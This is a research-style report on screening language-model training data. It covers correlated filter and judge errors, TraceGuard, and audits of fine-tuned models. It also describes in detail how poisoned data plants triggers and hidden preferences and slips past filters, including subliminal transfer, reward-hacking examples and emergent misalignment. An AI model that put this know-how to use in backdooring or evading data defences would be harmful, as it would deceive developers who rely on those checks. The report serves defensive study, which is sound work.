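With φ = 0.5, the chance that both filters catch a bad example is 0.30 + 0.5 × √(0.24 × 0.25), or about 42%. The chance that at least one catches it is 60% + 50% − 42%, or 68%. The table shows the results of both rules on a dataset of 10,000 examples, 100 of them bad.

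| Rule | Correlation | True positive rate | False positive rate | Bad removed | Good removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either flags | 0 | 80% | 7.9% | 80 | 777 | 9% |
| Either flags | 0.5 | 68% | 6.0% | 68 | 593 | 10% |
| Both flag | 0 | 30% | 0.15% | 30 | 15 | 67% |
| Both flag | 0.5 | 42% | 2.0% | 42 | 199 | 18% |

Correlation between the filters makes the second one less useful under either rule. When either flag is enough, the pair catches fewer bad examples than independent filters would. When both must agree, the pair catches more, but it also removes 199 good examples instead of 15. In the extreme case, where A flags everything that B flags, removing what either flags is the same as using A alone, and removing only what both flag is the same as using B alone.

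A developer can measure the overlap on good examples by running both filters on the calibration set. Suppose A flags 50 of 1,000 clean examples and B flags 30. If their false alarms were independent, about one or two examples would be flagged by both, so an overlap of 20 would be a clear sign that the false alarms are correlated. Measuring the overlap on bad examples requires labelled bad examples.

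False alarms also add up as the number of filters grows. Five independent filters, each with a false positive rate of 5%, would remove 23% of the good examples if one flag were enough to remove an example. To keep the total near 5%, the developer would have to set each filter's target false positive rate at about 1%, which would lower its true positive rate.

### How many votes a panel of judges is worth

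Language-model judges are especially likely to share mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each question had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is:

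effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation]

For the nine judges, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2. Adding more judges at this correlation would never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, whereas a simulated panel with independent errors reached about 94%. On a second set of questions, the best judge outperformed the panel, 84.2% to 77.7%.

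Kohli chose many questions on which people disagreed, so the judges might share fewer mistakes on easier material. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar problem on PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety dataset that supplied harmful answers for several of the filters described earlier. The paper's ten judges were equivalent to 2.9 independent votes on that dataset.

Using different models as judges makes their errors somewhat less correlated. In the same study, two judges that differed only in their training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so the best judges may also be ones that make the same mistakes. A judge and a word-frequency test should share fewer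 errors than two judges because they use different evidence, though none of these studies measured such a pair.

### Cheap filters first and people in the middle

Developers often run filters in order of how much compute they need, starting with a word list or an embedding comparison and ending with a judge. If the first filter deletes what it flags and the judge checks the rest, the pipeline removes every example that either one flags, but it saves little compute because the judge still checks most of the dataset. If the judge checks only what the first filter flags, the pipeline removes only the examples that both flag. With filter A first, the judge would then check 555 of the 10,000 examples (60 bad and 495 good), but the pipeline could never catch more than 60% of the bad ones.

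The first filter should therefore be set to allow more false alarms. If it caught 90% of the bad examples and flagged 30% of the good ones, the judge would check 3,060 examples. That would cut the cost of running the judge by more than two-thirds, and the two filters together could still catch up to 90% of the bad examples.

A developer can also use two filters to decide what people review. The developer removes examples that both filters flag, keeps those that neither flags, and sends the rest to a reviewer. If the filters' errors are independent, A and B disagree on 50 bad examples and 762 good ones, which take about 13.5 hours to review at a minute each. If the reviewer decides every case correctly, the system catches 80% of the bad examples and wrongly removes 0.15% of the good ones. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reviewer reads only about 420 examples, but the true positive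 rate falls to 68% and the false positive rate rises to 2.0%.

Agreement between filters is weak evidence that an example needs no review. In Kohli's test, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 questions, and about 9% of those answers were wrong. Someone who reviewed only the disputed questions would have missed all of these errors.

Reading a random sample of the examples the filters kept would help in principle, but few of them are bad. In the independent case, 20 bad examples remain among about 9,140 kept, so a sample of 500 would contain about one.

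### Agreement between rankings

*TraceGuard* (2026) combines rankings instead of yes-or-no flags. It measures six features of each example, such as whether examples with similar images also have similar text, and how often a phrase recurs across the dataset. It turns these features into five rankings and counts how many place the example in the top 10%. It screens image-text datasets, so its results may not apply to text-only prompts and answers.

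Counting works better than averaging because an attack may show up in only some of the features. Suppose a poisoned example is at the 99th percentile for one feature and the 50th for the other five. Its average percentile is 58, lower than that of a good example at the 70th percentile for all six. *TraceGuard* also lets a single extreme feature raise an example's position in more than one ranking.

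The filter uses the data it is screening to decide how much to remove, so it needs no calibration set. It tries several top fractions p of its main ranking and measures the contrast c for each, defined as the average count inside the selected group minus the average outside it. It then picks the fraction with the highest value of p × (c − 2). If the top 5% has a contrast of 3.5 and the top 10% has a contrast of 2.6, the values are 0.075 and 0.060, so it selects the top 5%. Finally, it looks for uncommon phrases shared by the selected examples and can use them to redefine the group.

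Across 19 kinds of attack, *TraceGuard* removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The best competing filter removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. In a separate comparison on five of the attacks, the attack success rate after training was at most 3.2% with *TraceGuard*. Removing the same number of examples by average rank left the rate between 24% and 100%, and always removing 5% of the data left it between 59% and 100%.

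*TraceGuard*'s weaknesses appear when a dataset contains little or no poison. It removed 5% to 10% of each of three clean datasets and 20% of a clean mixture of four sources. The false positive rate for one source, a collection of captioned web images called CC3M, was 5% when CC3M was screened alone but 41% when it was screened as part of the mixture. Against one attack, the filter removed 10% of the data but none of the poison at any of the four poisoning rates tested below 5%. Changing the image and text encoders could also reduce the share of poison caught from 100% to 1%.

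### What filtering costs the trained model

The *Insider Training* filters did not noticeably reduce the models' general ability or stop them from learning to give short answers. However, scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, varied from 0.19 to 0.57 across the filtered UK prompt sets at one point in training, so a small drop in ability could easily have gone unnoticed.

*TraceGuard* had larger effects, lowering accuracy on ordinary tasks by 10 to 19 points in three of its tests. The two largest drops apparently occurred because the poisoned examples had also been teaching the model its ordinary task. When the researchers repeated those two tests without false alarms, removing only the poisoned examples that the filter had found, accuracy was about 70% in both. That was slightly lower than with *TraceGuard* and far below the 90% and 88% without any removal, so false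 alarms do not explain the drops.

Catching most of the poisoned examples does not guarantee a safe model either. In another test, *TraceGuard* found 91% of them, yet the attack still succeeded 92% of the time after training. Removing all the poisoned examples reduced the rate to 1.6%. Each of these control results comes from a single training run.

### Correcting examples instead of deleting them

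If a bad example has a useful prompt, a developer can rewrite its answer instead of deleting the example. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) compared the two methods on data whose bad answers make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. After training on the unchanged data, 28.5% of the model's test answers were misaligned. Deleting half of the bad examples reduced the rate only to 26.3%, while rewriting the same examples reduced it to 14.1%. Rewriting also taught the model the task, because it supplied correct answers. These presumably counteracted some of the bad answers still in the data.

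A developer can also rewrite the whole dataset, which avoids having to find the bad examples. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) measured how this affects performance by training four models on original and rewritten versions of LIMA, a small instruction-tuning dataset. Rewriting generally improved average scores on seven benchmarks, and one method raised Qwen2.5-7B's instruction-following score by 8.1 points. Rewriting a large dataset takes more compute than judging it, since the model has to generate a full answer to every prompt instead of a one-word verdict. A developer would also have to check that the rewriting model had not turned refusals into helpful answers.

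Rewriting does not reliably remove poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues had another model paraphrase every answer, but the planted preference often survived. A more limited option is to keep the text but skip its riskiest parts during training. Wu and colleagues tested this method, called segment masking, and found that it protected models about as well as deleting whole examples.

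## Harmful training data that look harmless one example at a time

Deleting, rewriting and masking all change a dataset one example at a time, and most filters choose the examples in the same way. This works if a bad example is bad in any dataset, and if its text or its measured effect on a model reveals the harm. (The contrast score and a judge's first pass over a large sample are partial exceptions, since both look for patterns across examples.)

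However, one example usually fits several explanations, and the rest of the dataset determines which one the model learns.

### Clean data can make poison stronger

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which clean data strengthened the effect of poisoned data, rather than diluting it as a developer would expect.

In one experiment, the poisoned examples were small tasks in which the answer exploited the grading rule. For example, a prompt might ask for a poem and mention that the grader counts rhymes, and the answer would be a bare list of rhyming words. Each poisoned example had a system message stating that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. Developers sometimes add such messages as a safety measure called inoculation prompting, hoping that the model will link the bad behaviour to the message and behave well without it. The clean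 examples were the open model Qwen3-8B's own answers to similar tasks under the system message "You are a helpful assistant."

Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples, then asked it open questions unrelated to the tasks. A judge counted the misaligned answers, such as those expressing harmful or hostile aims that nobody had asked for. With the grading-script message in place, 4.3% of the original model's answers were misaligned. The rate rose to 6.7% after training on poisoned examples alone, and to 15.7% when only 20% of the examples (about 194) were poisoned and the rest were clean.

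Under the ordinary assistant message, the model trained on the mixture had a misalignment rate of only 4.5%, so a test in its normal setting would have missed the change. These rates come from the point in each training run where misalignment under the grading-script message was highest, so a developer who stopped training at another point might see less misalignment.

The effect was strongest when the clean examples resembled the poisoned ones. The table shows the rates under the grading-script message for different kinds of clean data, which again made up 80% of the dataset.

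| Clean data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 9.7% |
| CodeAlpaca (programming) | 8.8% |
| Open-Platypus (science and logic) | 7.6% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 6.0% |
| None (all examples poisoned) | 6.7% |

A second experiment gave a much larger effect. The poisoned examples were 5,000 lists of numbers generated by a copy of Qwen3-8B that had been told to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and every prompt included the name Michael. A model trained on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. When Clarke and colleagues added 100,000 clean lists whose prompts had other names or no name, the trained model answered in German 72.0% of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Extra training does not explain the change, because training on the 5,000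 lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect. Removing the names from all the prompts eliminated the German answers.

### The regression explanation

Suppose someone gets a rash after every restaurant meal, and all those meals contained prawns. Either the restaurant or the prawns could be responsible. If they then ate a few restaurant meals without prawns and got no rash, the prawns would be the more likely cause. Clean examples give a model the same kind of evidence about a trigger.

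Clarke and colleagues express this as a ridge regression, which fits coefficients to data while penalising large ones. One coefficient, t, measures how strongly the model links the trait (answering in German) to the task of continuing a list. The other, r, measures how strongly it links the trait to the trigger, "Michael". Their model amounts to choosing t and r to minimise:

nₚ(1 − t − r)² + (a + q × n꜀)t² + c × r²

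Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones. The constants a and c set the penalties. The poisoned examples contain both the task and the trigger, so fitting them only requires t + r to be close to 1. Fitting the clean examples moves t towards 0 because they contain the task without the trait. The penalty c is much larger than a because a name is a small part of a prompt, and linking a trait to it requires a larger coefficient.

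An ordinary question about Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the share of the trait that appears in the answer is r:

r = 1 / [1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀)]

With the paper's illustrative constants, a = 50 and c = 1,500, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives r = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or 0.03. The model links almost all of the trait to the task, so ordinary questions do not reveal it. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples reduces the last term from 30 to 0.015, and r rises to 0.76. If the added examples are unrelated to the task, q is 0 and r stays at 0.03.

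These values are close to the measured 0% and 72.0%, but the match is weak evidence for the formula because Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration. The formula also fails in one case. It predicts that poisoned examples alone can never raise r above about 0.03, but Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones.

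Clarke and colleagues built the poisoned data themselves and tested only two small language models. They nearly always used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and have not tested pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models. But they found the same effect in a small image classifier, which suggests that it is not specific to language models.

In practice, this problem arises when a developer combines data from several suppliers. Training a model on one supplier's batch and testing it would have revealed almost nothing about the number lists. A better test is to train a model on the mixture the developer plans to use, then include test prompts with features peculiar to one source, such as its system message or standard greeting. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before combining the sources, though they have not tested this.

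### Good answers in the wrong context

Whether an answer is good also depends on where the model will use what it learned. For example, an ambulance dispatcher's assistant should give out a caller's address, but an assistant for a shop should not. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports tests of models trained on datasets in which every example was appropriate in its own setting. The tests used related settings where the same behaviour was inappropriate. On questions about gender equality, misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. On privacy, they rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

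A judge with perfect criteria for the original setting would have kept all of these examples. To catch the problem, a developer has to describe the other settings in which the model will work and test the model in them.

### Traits that do not appear in the words

The experiment with number lists builds on subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from apparently unrelated text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a model on number sequences generated by another model that preferred owls, and it came to prefer owls too. Misalignment can pass between models in the same way. Such data contain no keywords for a filter to match or sentences for a judge to object to.

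Cloud and colleagues observed the effect only when both models shared a base model, so a developer can reduce the risk by recording which model generated each example. However, Draganov and colleagues have since reported a planted preference that passes between unrelated models. In their revised *Phantom Transfer* paper, they conclude that data-level defences "cannot be relied upon to prevent sophisticated poisoning attacks".

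Ordinary-looking text can have unexpected effects, just as strings of numbers can. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* presents 6,575 small datasets, most with about 150 ordinary-looking prompts and answers. Training on each one made a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours. Three of the four methods used to produce the datasets used the word lists described earlier as filters, while the fourth only told the models writing the data to avoid the words. The examples in one dataset are everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on them responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

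Reading the datasets was a poor way to predict these effects. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read examples from a selection of the datasets and predicted which of the eight behaviours each dataset would produce. In 63% of cases, they named a behaviour that the dataset did produce. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets produced several behaviours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%, but often by choosing resistance to being shut down, which two-thirds of the datasets in the test produced. In 57% of cases, it named the behaviour that the dataset was meant to produce, compared with 21% for the researchers.

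The researchers selected the datasets using a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 72% also had the intended effect on all five other models tested, the largest with 14 billion. But the effects were often small, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. The paper also cites a commercial case in which training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on data about business skills made the model more dishonest.

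### Narrow faults with broad effects

Sometimes a reader can see that an example is flawed but would not expect the flaw to affect a model's behavior on other tasks. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on insecure code could make it misaligned on questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. A security reviewer might reject the code, but a filter for violence or hate is not designed to catch it.

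The same code had little effect when the prompts said it was for educational purposes, according to the summary in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). A filter that scores only the answers would therefore score the harmful and nearly harmless versions of the dataset the same. Gradient scores can sometimes link the code to the harmful answers it causes, as described earlier.

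The size of the effect varies greatly. The same summary describes a test of nine open models in which only 0.68% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.07% without it. Bad medical advice had a clearer effect on one of the smaller open models. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports similar results for OLMo 3 7B, which gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before training. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave many more misaligned answers, most often to questions about safety and harm but also about its worldview and everyday relationships.

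These examples are easier to filter than number lists because each contains a mistake. A judge may catch the mistake if it is asked whether the advice is correct, but may miss it if asked only whether the advice is dangerous. Checking correctness requires a judge that knows the subject, and it would also remove some examples whose errors are harmless.

### Poison in an ordinary task

An attacker can also make a whole task, such as writing poems, trigger the unwanted behaviour, without needing a special word. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 ordinary ones so that the trained model would mention a chosen kind of content, such as a year or a place, whenever it wrote a poem.

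Attack success is the share of poems that contain the planted content, and spillover is the share of answers on other tasks that contain it. The change in usefulness is the average absolute difference from the original model's scores on three general tests. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Mean attack success | Highest attack success | Mean spillover | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
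| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.6% | 81.5% | 0.46% | 0.9 points |
| Mistral 7B | 25.9% | 57.1% | 1.33% | 2.0 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.5% | 91.5% | 0.16% | 0.8 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35.8% | 70.8% | 0.25% | 1.0 points |
| Qwen2 32B | 47.6% | 91.0% | 0.18% | 0.9 points |

Each mean covers 16 versions of the attack. Across all 12 models, mean attack success was 38.8%, mean spillover was 0.47%, and usefulness changed by 1.0 point on average. A developer who tested a poisoned model on general knowledge, or on any task except poetry, would probably have noticed nothing. Larger models were no safer than smaller ones. The attack was weaker on two story-writing tasks, where mean success was 22.0% and 12.3%.

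Attack success also depended on the training method. It averaged 43.1% with LoRA but only 4.7% when Sun and colleagues trained all the weights. Full fine-tuning is still not safe, because later tests by some of the same researchers produced strong attacks with it, though in one set of models only at the higher of two learning rates. Training the models to predict the prompts as well as the answers reduced mean attack success from 38.6% to 17.7%.

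Sun and colleagues did not test any filters, so their results do not show whether the poison would have passed one. The versions that worked best repeated the planted content several times in each answer, which ought to make them easier to catch with a word-frequency test. A judge that checks whether examples fit the task is less promising, because such a judge found few of the on-task poisoned examples in the maths data described earlier.

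### How many missed examples matter

Ten examples in about a thousand is roughly 1%, but the share needed may be far smaller in a much larger dataset. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean data. Anthropic, which took part in the study, argues in its summary that measuring an attack by percentage is unrealistic, because larger models train on more text and a fixed percentage would require an attacker to plant an implausible amount.

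If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough for an attack to work, whether the dataset has a million documents or a billion, then the true positive rate a filter needs depends on how many the attacker plants. Suppose the attacker plants 5,000 and 250 are enough. A filter that catches 90% leaves 500, so the attack may still work. The filter would have to catch more than 95% to leave fewer than 250.

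Souly and colleagues' main result is about pretraining, so 250 is not a safety limit for instruction-tuning data. Results from fine-tuning are less consistent. In the experiment with German answers, Qwen3-8B learned the behaviour from about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones. Clarke and colleagues also found that the same share of poison could work in a large dataset and fail in a small one. Draganov and colleagues found that the share mattered more than the number: 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in 10,000. A developer therefore cannot assume that a small number or a small share of missed examples is harmless without testing the trained model.

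### What filters still catch

Filters still work against conspicuous poison. Draganov and colleagues tested a word-frequency filter and a judge on a standard backdoor dataset whose trigger was an invented word. Both caught every poisoned example. The word-frequency filter had no false positives. The judge also removed 6% of the examples without the trigger, but these removals were not really mistakes, because the examples were misaligned anyway.

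A judge can also catch subtler poison if it is told what to look for. In another test, Draganov and colleagues mixed 1,035 examples whose answers contained a hidden code with 1,035 ordinary ones. When given a description of the attack and the code, a judge removed every coded example and no others. Developers rarely have that information in advance, but they may have it after an attack becomes public. Screening old datasets again could then be worthwhile.

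### Auditing the model after training

Problems that cannot be found in the data may still be found by testing the trained model, most simply by asking it direct questions. Draganov and colleagues asked their poisoned models questions such as "What's your favourite thing?", and a judge noted whether anything seemed wrong. The judge raised a concern in every evaluation of the models with an ordinary planted preference, but also in 30% of the evaluations of a clean model. Direct questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

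*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) presents a more systematic audit for poison attached to a task. The audit compares the fine-tuned model with the original and needs neither the training data nor the weights.

The audit first looks for tasks on which training changed the model most. It gives both models the same prompts from 141 tasks and compares the probabilities they assign to each possible next token. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities and m is their average, the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

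D(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

KL(p, m) is the sum, over all tokens, of p × log(p/m). If both models give each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, D is 0. If one model instead gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, D is about 0.10. The audit averages D over many positions and prompts for each task, then keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

Ordinary training also changes a model's predictions, so the audit then examines what the model writes. It collects 90 answers from each model on each of the three tasks and flags the fine-tuned model if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of its answers but never in the original model's. For example, it would flag a travel assistant that named the same hotel chain in 63 of 90 answers if the original model never named it.

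Sun and colleagues tested the audit on 108 poisoned models based on Llama 3.1 8B and 108 based on Qwen2.5 7B. It identified the poisoned task in 56 of the Llama models and 61 of the Qwen models. Many of the missed attacks were weak, though an attack that succeeds half the time can still do damage. In 53 of the Llama models, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers on the poisoned task, and the audit identified the task in 45 of these. It identified the task in only 11 of the other 55, where the content appeared less often.

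It flagged one of 30 clean models, because the phrase "make sure" recurred in that model's dialogue summaries. One false alarm in 30 models is too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. Without the comparison with the original model, the search for recurring phrases would have flagged 28 of the 30 clean models.

The audit depends heavily on its list of tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean. Checking the answers on all 141 tasks did not solve this problem, because it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and identified the right task in only 16 of the 108 poisoned ones. Rewording the prompts reduced correct identifications from 55 to 34, partly because it also weakened the attacks. The audit can also miss planted content that varies between answers, because it looks for a repeated phrase.

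Access to the model's internal states did not help. Using token probabilities placed the poisoned task among the top three for 73 of the Llama models, while comparing hidden states with the original model's did so for only 25. An existing trigger-reconstruction method flagged none of the 18 task-poisoned models Sun and colleagues tested it on, because these models had no trigger to reconstruct.

A developer who has the training data can use the audit's output to search it. In one poisoned Llama model, the planted content was the name of a Central American country, but the word that led to detection was "shiny", which appeared in 74% of the model's poems. A keyword search for "shiny" would have found three of the ten poisoned training examples and none of the 1,000 ordinary ones, and reading those three together might have revealed what the other seven had in common.
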